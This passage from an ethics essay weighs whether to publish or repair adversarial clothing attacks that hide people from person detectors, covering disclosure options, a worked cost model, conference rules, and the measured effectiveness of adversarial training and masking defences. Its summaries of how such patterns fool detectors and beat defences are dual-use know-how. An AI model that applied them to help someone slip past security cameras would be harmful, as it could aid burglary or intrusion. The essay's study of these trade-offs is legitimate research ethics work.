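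### Who could repair the detector, and how fast

Defenders, too, may already know about the flaw. In 2019 it was news that a printed square could hide a person from YOLO. Operators have had seven years to learn this, so another pattern against another version of YOLO causes little concern. Showing that a particular bank's alarm has the flaw could still be valuable, because the bank may have assumed that its system was an exception.

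The next factors are how many more people will work on a solution after publication and whether they can find one. A weakness can be superficial or part of how the system works, and detectors have both kinds. Goldstein says an operator can train a detector to resist any one known pattern, but someone can then compute a different one. General resistance is much harder. He doubted that surveillance organisations would adopt the methods available at the time, because they tended to make detectors perform poorly.

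If nobody can fix a weakness, detecting when someone exploits it may be enough, though Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this can be impractical. To catch someone impersonating its chief executive, a company might have to monitor everyone's calls and tolerate false alarms about real people. Software that looked for adversarial clothing would also raise false alarms about people in ordinary shirts with bold patterns.

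Once a repair exists, it has to reach the cameras. A supplier that runs the detector on its own servers can update every customer overnight. If the detector runs inside thousands of cameras in small shops, some owners will never install the update. The student should therefore estimate the repair time for the slowest operator whose detector failing would hurt people. That operator may take years longer than a large bank.

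### When the repair does harm

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, and they say that the general benefits of open science might outweigh a loss of security. Their framework can handle deliberate misuse by a repressive state if whoever applies it identifies the attacker and the defender correctly. One misuse they mention is face recognition aimed at vulnerable groups. If police use a detector to hunt peaceful demonstrators, the police are misusing the technology and a demonstrator in a patterned shirt is defending herself, so engineers who repair the detector are helping the attacker.

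The usual reasons for disclosing a flaw count against disclosure when the detector belongs to a repressive state. Repairing the face check on a vault protects the bank and employees like Maria, so it helps if the repair is cheap, complete and quick to spread. Repairing the state's detector ends the dissidents' protection, and a cheap, complete repair ends it sooner and for more people. The dissidents would be best off if nobody could repair the flaw, though an unrepairable flaw in the vault's face check would be a disaster for the bank.

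The repair may also expand surveillance. In their paper on the politics of such attacks, Albert and colleagues imagine a state that uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest. The protesters put on masks, so the state gets software that recognises partly covered faces. They switch to adversarial clothing, and the state hardens its software with a publicly available toolkit. When they try adversarial glasses, the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or their way of walking. Albert and colleagues admit that the glasses may sound far-fetched, but their worry is reasonable. A scarf doesn't disguise a person's walk, and the new cameras would affect everyone else in the city too.

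Some attacks help people investigate a system rather than hide from it. One kind can reveal whether a company used a particular photograph to train its face recognition software, which might help the person in the picture sue. Fixing the flaw would protect the privacy of the people in the training data, but it would also protect the company from that lawsuit. In such a case, whether the fix is good depends on who has been using the flaw and why.

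### A worked example

An invented example shows how the answer can reverse. Let

value = T(pb − ch) + V

T is the number of days between publication and repair. During that time, p protesters each gain a benefit b per day from the pattern, while c criminals each use it to do harm h per day. V is the value of the repair itself, which is negative if the repair does more harm than good. The student sets the value of keeping quiet at 0 and compares everything else with it.

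Suppose that T = 90, p = 200, b = 1, c = 5 and h = 20 for a repressive state's detector. The protesters gain 200 a day in total and the criminals do 100 of harm, so the 90 days before the repair are worth 100 each, or 9,000 in total. If V = −12,000, open publication has a net value of −3,000.

A repair does harm only if it takes away something people already had or would otherwise have got. If it just put everyone back where they were before publication, V would be 0 and publishing would net +9,000. V could be this low if, for example, 40 dissidents already rely on similar patterns and each loses 1 a day for the next 300 days, a total loss of 12,000. A student worried about wasting a flaw by publishing it should therefore try to find out whether anyone is using it.

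Suppose a bank vault's night alarm runs the same detector. No protester needs to get past it, so p = 0. Let V = +12,000, perhaps because two thieves who already know the flaw would otherwise each do 20 of harm a day for 300 days. Open publication lets five criminals do 9,000 of harm before the repair, so the result is +3,000. If the student tells the bank privately, it can repair the alarm before anyone else hears about the flaw, so T = 0 and the result is +12,000.

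Privately notifying the repressive state would also make T = 0, but the result would be −12,000. In the case of the state's detector, silence is the best of these choices and private notice is the worst, while the reverse is true for the vault.

If the state takes more than 120 days to make the repair, open publication does more good than harm, because the protesters have more time to use the pattern. The break-even point is also 120 days for the bank, but there a longer repair means that open publication does more harm than good.

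These results are sensitive to small changes in the estimates. With three criminals instead of five, the result for the state rises from −3,000 to +600, and nobody could predict the number of criminals that precisely. The student can use the formula to work out which facts to look for, but she can't rely on it alone to decide.

The calculation also lets small gains to many protesters cancel out a serious injury to one burglary victim, who might reasonably object. It counts every day equally, though protection is worth far more during the week of a large march. It assumes that honest tests have shown that the pattern works, since b would be negative if protesters trusted one that failed. It also leaves out what the public gains from learning that expensive cameras are easy to fool, which might persuade a city council not to buy them.

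Another complication is that the bank and the police both use the student's detector. If we add the two results, assuming different criminals in each case, open publication nets 0. Telling the supplier also nets 0, because its next update would reach the police as well as the bank. If she tells only the bank, and the bank protects the vault without changing the detector, for example by adding a motion sensor, the result is +12,000. She therefore has reason to look for a remedy that only the bank can use before reporting the flaw to a supplier that serves both.

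### From full release to silence

We can use the same invented numbers to compare the student's options. Suppose the student publishes the paper without code, and only a fifth as many people can use the method, which leaves 40 protesters and one criminal. Suppose also that the operator's engineers rebuild the program themselves and finish the repair just as quickly.

| Option | Repressive state | Bank vault |
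|---|---|---|
| Full release with code | −3,000 | +3,000 |
| Paper without code | −10,200 | +10,200 |
| Private notice to the operator | −12,000 | +12,000 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |

Full release helps science most, because other researchers can check the result, compare it fairly with their own, and look for defences. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, compared their clothes with four earlier attacks by running the original teams' code. Full release also gives the most help to people with little skill, whether they want to attend a demonstration or break into a warehouse undetected.

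Publishing a paper without code is a sensible compromise in the vault case. In the case of the repressive state, it is nearly as bad as telling the police, because the police's supplier has engineers who can rebuild the program and most dissidents don't. A cautious researcher could easily choose this option in the wrong case. Withholding the code also achieves little if the paper includes a printable picture of the pattern.

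To give private notice, the student has to know whom to notify. That is easy with a bank, but outsiders don't know who makes the software at Kottbusser Tor, and a pattern computed against an open-source model may affect hundreds of operators she can't identify. Operators may also ignore a private warning, which is why security researchers usually set a deadline after which they will publish. A bank that has done nothing for months has little right to complain if they then do so.

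Delaying publication helps if somebody uses the time. Publishing after the bank has repaired its alarm keeps nearly all the benefit of telling the bank privately, and it lets other researchers learn from the flaw. If the student tells nobody and waits six months, she mostly postpones the effects of publishing. She could use those months to prepare a defence, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest, though defending a repressive state's detector would make matters worse.

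Silence has a value of 0 only if nobody else finds the flaw. If thieves are already using it, a student who keeps quiet lets them rob the bank when a single email might have stopped them. She may also lose a publication that she needs to finish her doctorate, which is a real loss but a small one compared with a dissident's freedom.

She could also release the code only to people she approves. The team behind Grover, a program that generates fake news so that others can learn to detect it, at first sent its largest models only to researchers who asked by email. This is harder with protest clothing, because dissidents can't safely prove who they are, and the police would want a list of people who asked for a way past the cameras. Sharing the pattern with a trusted human rights group avoids the list, but then a few people decide who gets protection.

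### What the clothing researchers did

The teams in Leuven and Maryland both chose full release. Thys and colleagues linked to their source code in the same paper that warned about intruders. That choice was probably reasonable in 2019, because the warning was new, the target was a free research model, and people would easily notice a burglar holding a brightly coloured square in front of his stomach.

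But Shevlane and Dafoe caution against judging research by the weaknesses of its first results. When GPT-2 came out, some people thought it harmless because nobody could control what it wrote about, but later models soon fixed that. Likewise, the cardboard square led to whole outfits that work from nearly every direction. A researcher should consider what a line of work is likely to produce within a few years, though the Leuven team could hardly have stopped this work by withholding its code.

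The Maryland team was more enthusiastic about sharing its method. When a Reddit user asked whether someone could write a program to generate such patterns, Goldstein linked to the team's code and wrote, "You can do it yourself!" He was equally open about the sweater's limits. Facebook's AI division supported the project, according to the University of Maryland page, so at least one large company with an interest in computer vision presumably knew about it early.

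In 2022, four graduate students at Wuhan University showed a coat called InvisDefense, which has a camouflage print for daytime and heating and cooling elements to confuse infrared cameras at night. It won a first prize in a cybersecurity contest supported by Huawei. Wuhan University (2023) reports that the team made about 700 failed attempts, and that the coat reduced pedestrian detection accuracy by 57 per cent in campus tests.

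The students gave two reasons for making the coat. In VICE's *Chinese Students Invent Coat That Makes People Invisible to AI Security Cameras*, Wei Hui, who designed the algorithm, says that it protects people's privacy and should help machine vision improve because "we're basically finding loopholes". The team told reporters that developers could use its findings to refine recognition technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’*.

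Protecting the coat's wearers conflicts with helping camera makers improve detection. If the makers fix the flaw, a customer who paid the planned price of 500 yuan ($71) has only an ordinary camouflage coat. Better detection may be welcome in a car, but it can do great harm in a country that uses cameras against dissidents and Uyghurs. The students may have had little choice about how to describe their work, since a Chinese team that said it wanted to defeat the state's cameras would have been taking a serious risk. Wuhan University reports two patents, a conference paper and the supervising professor's hope that the coat will contribute to national defence. With that much publicity, camera operators learned of the flaw at the same time as everyone else.

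Recent papers include surprisingly little discussion of whether to publish an attack method. Zhou and colleagues submitted their code with their paper and promised to make it public once the paper was accepted. The paper mentions that such attacks create safety and privacy risks, but it has no ethics section and doesn't explain why releasing the code is the right choice.

Long and colleagues discuss privacy at length in their paper on the heated T-shirt, published at a major computer vision conference in 2026, but they never mention burglars. They cite the EU's AI Act, complain that most countries regulate surveillance poorly, and say that they anonymised the faces in their videos. The paper has no link to code, but it describes the garment's layers and materials in enough detail for a skilled reader to copy much of it.

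Wang and colleagues include no ethics section or statement about code in their August 2026 paper on camouflage tiles. They open with the danger that missed detections pose to security systems and end by presenting their work as a step towards "the practical deployment of adversarial attacks in the real world". Readers may want to know who would deploy these attacks, especially since many of the team work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

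### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has the most detailed rules of the AI venues discussed here. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". Authors whose work might create such vulnerabilities should recommend or provide protection against them. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, authors should release it with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

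This is good advice for the vault. In a repressive state, however, the system's owner is the police, and following the procedure would mean choosing the worst option in the table. It would also conflict with another clause in the handbook, which strongly discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy and liberty. A third clause bans circulating research that facilitates illegal activity. Read literally, it might cover a paper on face paint wherever a government has outlawed masks. The organisers seem to have noticed the difficulty, since they ask for additional information from authors who couldn't comply with a law because of human rights violations, but they don't say which clause takes precedence.

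NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code, but a description of the code can be enough if it lets others reproduce the results. Authors can therefore withhold their code as long as they disclose their method. The conference can reject a paper that breaks its ethics code, or revoke its publication later. In practice, ethics reviewers mainly see papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged, and NeurIPS (2026) says in a call for volunteers that the main reviews alone decide which papers are accepted.

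CVPR, the computer vision conference where Long and colleagues presented the heated T-shirt, words its requests more gently. In 2022, it strongly encouraged authors to discuss the ethical and social consequences of their work in concrete terms. In its 2024 guidelines, it asked researchers to consider possible harms as well as benefits and to take measures that reduce the risk. Its 2026 reviewer instructions also include a section on ethics, and ECCV, its European counterpart, based its 2026 guidelines on the CVPR text. This encouragement has evidently not led clothing researchers to write about burglars or dissidents.

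The journal TMLR uses adversarial attacks as an example in its ethics guidelines. If a new attack might give malicious people too much power, the journal expects authors to offer defences or other ways to limit the harm, as is standard in computer security. This is a better rule for a paper on vaults than asking for a paragraph of reflection, but following it in a paper on protest clothing means giving the police a way to fix the flaw as well as revealing it.

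USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, handles this problem better. Since its 2026 edition, it has required every submission to analyse how the research affects each group with a stake in it. It also expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they haven't. An author who has to list the affected groups will find it hard to leave out the people the cameras watch, and may notice that fixing the detector would hurt them.

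The timing matters as much as the wording. Paschal Amusuo, who co-wrote a guide to such analyses, admits in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* to having considered risks only when writing up the paper. Amusuo says the new rules push researchers to consider them much earlier. By the time a conference sees a paper on adversarial clothing, the researchers have often posted it online, and a reviewer can't withdraw it. A supervisor who asks how the pattern could affect dissidents and burglars before the student starts computing it will have more influence than any reviewer.

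### States with their own researchers

Secrecy may favour the operators with the most engineers. The Chinese Academy of Military Science has people who can design adversarial clothing, so it doesn't need student research from Leuven to learn how the patterns work. If universities stopped publishing, dissidents, journalists and small security firms would lose access to this knowledge, but military laboratories would still have it. The public would also find it harder to judge a government's claims about its cameras.

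Shevlane and Dafoe respond to this kind of argument that states are the hardest wrongdoers to influence, but that a researcher should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Even a state that can rebuild a program from a paper might never have had the idea on its own.

The first part of that answer is convincing for burglary, because most burglars have no laboratory and publication could really help them. It is much weaker for persecution, where the wrongdoer who matters most is also the most capable. If a state already knows a general method, withholding it mainly keeps it from the state's victims. The second part is stronger, but it applies to few of the recent clothing papers, which mostly refine a method that everybody in the field has known since 2019.

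A flaw in a particular system is different, because even a state with excellent researchers may not know which of its detector's many weaknesses the protesters in one city have found. If the student learns this by accident, publishing it could get people arrested. A paper can make the same scientific point about an open-source model without naming the city or the system. She has no duty to tell the police, but if she finds a flaw in a bank's night alarm, she should tell the bank the same day.

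## Deciding whether to make detectors resistant to attack

Suppose the bank passes the student's warning on to the company that supplies its detector, and the company asks an engineer to make it resistant to attack. Some of the company's other customers are police forces. The engineer needs to know how well the defences work and what drawbacks they have, and then whether every customer should have them.

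### Training on attacked images

The most reliable defence known is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the detector while they train it and teach it to find the people anyway. In simplified form, they try to solve this problem:

min_θ Eₓ [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is the set of correct boxes, and δ is a change an attacker might make to the picture. The detector f has weights θ, and L measures how wrong its boxes are. The inner part, max_δ, finds the change that causes the largest error. The outer part, min_θ, adjusts the weights to make this worst error as small as possible on average. A clothing designer instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern.

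The difficulty in training a detector to resist attacks is choosing which changes to train it on. equalAIs, a 2018 project that altered photographs so that software couldn't find the faces in them, warned that this training helps only against the type of attack used in it and usually makes the model slightly worse on normal pictures.

Newer methods do better against unfamiliar attacks. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors on pictures with small, strong patches on the objects and faint noise over the whole image. They then tested the detectors on simulated people in adversarial clothing, which the training had not included. Against the repeating texture of 2022, training raised the average precision of an ordinary Faster R-CNN from 0.2 to 60.2 out of 100. The simulated attacker had full access to the trained detector, so a real wearer would usually have less success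 evading it. On photographs of people without adversarial patterns, training lowered the score only from 96.2 to 95.4.

Training with bigger patches made the results worse, even though it might seem the obvious way to prepare for whole outfits. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches leave too little of the person's image for the detector to learn from.

### Finding and masking the pattern

Another kind of defence cleans up the picture before it reaches the detector. Software looks for areas with unusually sharp or disordered detail and blurs them or blanks them out. Some related methods work inside the network instead, limiting the abnormally large values that adversarial patterns tend to produce.

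Defenses against adversarial clothing can mistake an ordinary shirt with a bold print for an attack. In simulations reported in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, one masking method cut average precision on people in harmless random patterns from 89 to 48. The method is meant to keep detectors from missing people, but an operator who installed it would have a detector that misses people in bold prints.

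*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that combines masking with adversarial training. The software separates coarse from fine detail and blurs any area where the contrast is too strong. A designer can avoid the blurring with a fainter pattern, but adversarial training is good at resisting those.

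On videos of people wearing two older adversarial designs, the detector with the combined defence scored 100 out of 100, while the undefended detector scored 0.2 and 5.9. The designers had optimised those clothes to fool a detector with no defence. When Zhang and colleagues simulated new clothes optimised to fool their defended detector, its scores fell to 70 and 55.

The defence also makes the detector less accurate and slower. A standard accuracy score for many kinds of object fell from 0.374 to 0.349, and the time to process each picture rose from 22.5 to 57 milliseconds, too slow for the graphics card used in the tests to keep up with a single camera running at 25 frames a second. YOLOv8 was harder to protect. Adversarial training reduced its ordinary accuracy so much that the team replaced the part of the network that extracts features, and even then it scored only about 65 on people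 without adversarial patterns.

### One outfit against nine defences

In October 2025, researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested nine earlier defences against a real shirt and pair of trousers. They designed a single pattern to fool three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector: one undefended, one adversarially trained, and one that limits abnormal numbers inside the network. They then filmed two people turning in circles in the printed clothes. The attack success rate was 96.06 per cent against the undefended detector and at least 64.84 per cent against every defended one.

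Adversarial training was the most effective defence. Two of the masking methods made no difference, and limiting the abnormal numbers was slightly worse than doing nothing, at 98.44 per cent. The pattern also beat seven defences that the team had not used in designing it, so hiding which defence an operator has installed may not help much. The evidence is limited because both wearers were in their twenties and at least 178 centimetres tall, and the nine defences tested did not include the two newer ones.

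The same researchers also made an outfit using only the undefended detector. It too succeeded 96 per cent of the time against that detector, but only 5 per cent of the time against the adversarially trained one. Hardening therefore works very well against people who don't prepare for it and much less well against people who do. A protester in a shop-bought shirt probably hasn't prepared for it, but a dishonest employee with a copy of the company's hardened detector could have.

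Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua helped design two of the attacks, the 2022 texture and the outfit that beat nine defences, as well as both of the newer defences. The work of Hu's laboratory fits Harvey's claim that attacks strengthen neural networks fairly well.

### Checking across time and sensors

An operator can also compare the detector's output with other evidence. People don't vanish in the middle of an empty square, so if the box around someone disappears there, the software can keep the track open or alert a guard. If a thermal camera picks up a human shape where the ordinary camera's detector finds nobody, the detector may have missed someone.

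Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining such checks with a hardened detector rather than relying on any one of them. They also warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera or the distance changes. A second camera costs money, a dog or a warm engine can cause false alarms, and some clothing already targets both kinds of camera. But these checks improve security only where somebody installs them, so an engineer can use them to protect a vault without helping every police force that uses the same detector.

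### What researchers say about robustness

Researchers who work on defences mostly assume that a more robust detector is better for the world. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) tested this by reading 91 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, the first year the conference required a statement of each paper's social impact. It found that 62 of the 88 papers with a statement treated robustness as an end in itself, whatever the system was for. It also found that 38 of the 88 cast attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 didn't clearly say.

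The study's four researchers read the statements themselves. At least two of them judged each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They dropped a question about whether technology is neutral because they couldn't answer it reliably. But they wanted to see more attacks used for good, and readers with other views might have sorted some statements differently. Many statements praised robustness because it would make AI safe enough for dangerous work. Someone who wants a robust detector so that cars don't hit people values robustness as a means, even if they never mention a case where it would do harm.

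The statements are also weak evidence of what their writers believe. The requirement was new, and 58 of the 88 statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so many researchers probably wrote them only because they had to. Some may never have thought about protesters, which doesn't mean they oppose them. The statements do show what researchers thought reviewers would accept, and most researchers evidently expected reviewers to accept a statement that didn't ask who might have a good reason to attack.

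Even careful statements can overlook attackers who are not malicious. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke thirteen published defences, explains that the team first warned the researchers who designed them. It concludes that the paper will help people who build defences far more than it could help a "malicious actor", the only kind of attacker it discusses.

The habit seems to have survived in later work. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) argues that it should have a positive impact on society because it identifies factors related to attacks. Both that paper and *Frame the adversary* (2026) reprint the NeurIPS guidelines, which list surveillance among the possible harms. In a related field, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out hacking and found that 68 per cent contained some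 statement on ethics, but only 44 per cent noted both good and bad effects.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to more effective surveillance and invade people's privacy, but they believe the gain in security generally outweighs this. They don't explain how they weighed the two, and they count video surveillance for public safety among the benefits. Two members of the team work for Huawei. In 2020, The Washington Post reported on a Huawei document describing a test of face recognition that could alert police when it recognised a Uyghur. Huawei said this was only a test and had no real-world use. When people from that company help build a better detector, the paper should discuss the risk of misuse in more than a sentence about responsible deployment.

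It would be just as careless to assume that attackers are good. Many members of Wang's team, which designed the camouflage tiles, work for the Chinese military, a powerful institution.

### Would the police have turned to gait anyway?

Hardening may also affect which technology a state uses next. In the scenario Albert and colleagues published in 2020, a state hardens its face recognition against masks and adversarial clothing. When protesters put on adversarial glasses, the state turns to identifying people by their irises and the way they walk.

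This argument against hardening has a gap. The state in the story turns to gait recognition because the glasses work. If the hardened software had resisted them, the state would have had less reason to switch. The scenario shows how a long contest can harm bystanders, but it gives less support for blaming defenders.

Events since then also suggest that states take most of these steps for other reasons. Software for recognising covered faces spread in 2020 because people were wearing masks during the pandemic. Japan's police had been testing gait recognition since 2013, according to an AP report quoted by Best Practice AI. Chinese police were using it on the streets of Beijing and Shanghai by 2018, according to Security Today's *New Surveillance Tool* (2018). The manufacturer, Watrix, said that its software worked from up to 50 metres away and didn't need people to look at the camera, according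 to Biometric Update's *Chinese police using Watrix gait biometrics as company plans major funding round*. Those advantages would appeal to police even if adversarial clothing didn't exist.

*AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes a system meant to recognize people by their gait when their faces are blurry, hidden or too small. In October 2026, Indian police arrested a man suspected of beating an 82-year-old woman in her home, after studying his walk in footage from more than 80 cameras, according to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026). Biometric Update's *Indian police turn to gait biometrics in high profile murder investigation* reports that a murder trial in the European Union used gait as evidence in 2025. It also quotes a former Delhi police officer who says gait is not conclusive by itself.

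Police are adding gait recognition to face recognition rather than replacing it. More than a dozen forces in England and Wales have used live face recognition, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Iris recognition looks like the least likely part of the scenario for a crowd, since scanners usually need a person to be close and facing the camera, and sunglasses would defeat them.

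So protesters aren't to blame for gait recognition, though evasion might still speed its development or help a police chief argue for funding. Hardening detectors could affect gait recognition more directly. According to IEEE's *Gait recognition*, one common method extracts a person's outline from each frame and combines the outlines into a single picture. The system therefore has to find the person first. A shirt that prevents this may defeat gait recognition too, and a hardened detector may make it work again. Fixed cameras can also find an outline by comparing the scene with an image of the same scene without people, so the shirt may not help for long.

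Other methods don't depend on an image. Uko (2026), in *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*, reports on researchers who recognised people by how their bodies distort radio waves. A printed pattern doesn't prevent this kind of recognition.

Hardening a detector for a repressive state would expose people who rely on its flaw now. An engineer asked to do this therefore has a simpler reason to refuse than fear of what might follow.

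### What suppliers can refuse

Most engineers can't choose their employer's customers, so Albert and colleagues also propose that suppliers follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for and prevent harm that their products may cause. Suppliers would also turn away governments with poor human rights records and refuse to help any client harden a system against people defending their rights. Their products would log how clients use them and any attacks on them, and might shut down when misused.

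The proposals borrow from earlier ones for companies that sell spyware to governments, and those companies have a discouraging record. The Italian company Hacking Team said it would not supply governments that used its products for serious abuses, but documents leaked in 2015 showed it had sold to Sudan and Ethiopia. NSO Group, an Israeli company, promised in 2019 to follow the UN principles. Two years later, Amnesty International found traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and activists, and some of the traces dated from well after the promise.

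Voluntary rules sometimes had an effect. When NSO learned that someone had used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyers, it had an adviser warn them and later ended the contract. But few victims have such prominent lawyers. The US government put more pressure on NSO in November 2021 by restricting American exports to it. Albert and colleagues say that voluntary practices have limited effect against organised abuse, so their proposals probably need to be backed by export controls.

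Refusing a client may achieve even less with detectors than with spyware, because a government that loses its detector supplier can download another detector, and the code for both of the newer defences is free. Spyware suppliers provide a stream of newly discovered flaws in phones, which are hard to replace. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped or paused sales of face recognition to American police, who could still buy it from other companies. Refusal works best against a police force without good engineers of its own, which needs the supplier to fit the software to its cameras and keep it working.

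The proposal to log attacks is risky. In a repressive state, a record of every attack on a detector would show where and when people in adversarial clothing walked past, which the police would want to know. Any defence that finds the pattern in order to mask it carries the same risk, because the software could easily send an alert as well. Suppliers should make the software discard those findings and instead log what the operator does, such as whose face an officer searched for and why. A log like that would have helped Glukhin, who couldn't prove that the Moscow police had used face recognition on him. The log needs to be stored where the police can't delete it, though a government that wants to hide its searches will probably buy another product.

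### One repair, two uses

Many engineers would argue for hardening detectors even though some police forces misuse them. A car that detects a pedestrian in time can save a life, and a bank door that rejects a fake face protects the bank's customers. If engineers leave detectors vulnerable because of police misuse, people who have nothing to do with those forces may get hurt.

The reply is strong for the bank, because a thief can choose what to wear, so even a weakness that hardly ever shows up by accident is dangerous. It is weaker for the car, because almost nobody wants to hide from one. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians, ten of them in adversarial shirts. An ordinary detector misses nine of the ten wearers and 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. If hardening cuts the missed wearers to four but raises the miss rate for everyone else to 1.1 per cent, the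 cars detect five more wearers and miss about 1,000 more people in normal clothes. Hardening makes cars safer only if it barely reduces ordinary accuracy, or if people start attacking cars on purpose, for example by putting stickers on road signs.

Defenders of hardening also point out that nobody can confine it to good uses. A researcher quoted in *Adversarial for Good?* says the same of machine learning in general, and it is true of published methods. Li and colleagues trained their detectors on 80 kinds of everyday object, and those detectors were better at finding people in adversarial clothes. The same training could improve detection in a car or a police camera.

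Unlike a researcher who publishes a paper, a company can choose who gets the finished product. It can supply a hardened detector to a bank and leave it out of the next police update. It can also choose a defence that doesn't transfer to other uses, such as a second camera at a vault or a radar sensor in a car. Hardening a face check at a door is easier to justify than hardening a person detector, because it mainly prevents impersonation. An engineer should consider these options before hardening a detector that all of the company's customers share.

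Some uses can't be fully separated. Berlin's transport company plans to extend its detection cameras from tunnels and tracks to public areas. In the tunnels and on the tracks, failing to detect someone could be fatal, and nobody has a claim to hide. Hardening the detector for the tunnels is right even though passengers on the platforms will lose a way to avoid it. Those passengers can challenge the laws they live under, and a person on the tracks may have only a minute to be rescued.

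If the customer is a police force that arrests peaceful demonstrators, the engineer should refuse the work, even if a rival company would do it a month later. That delay may protect people who are marching next week.
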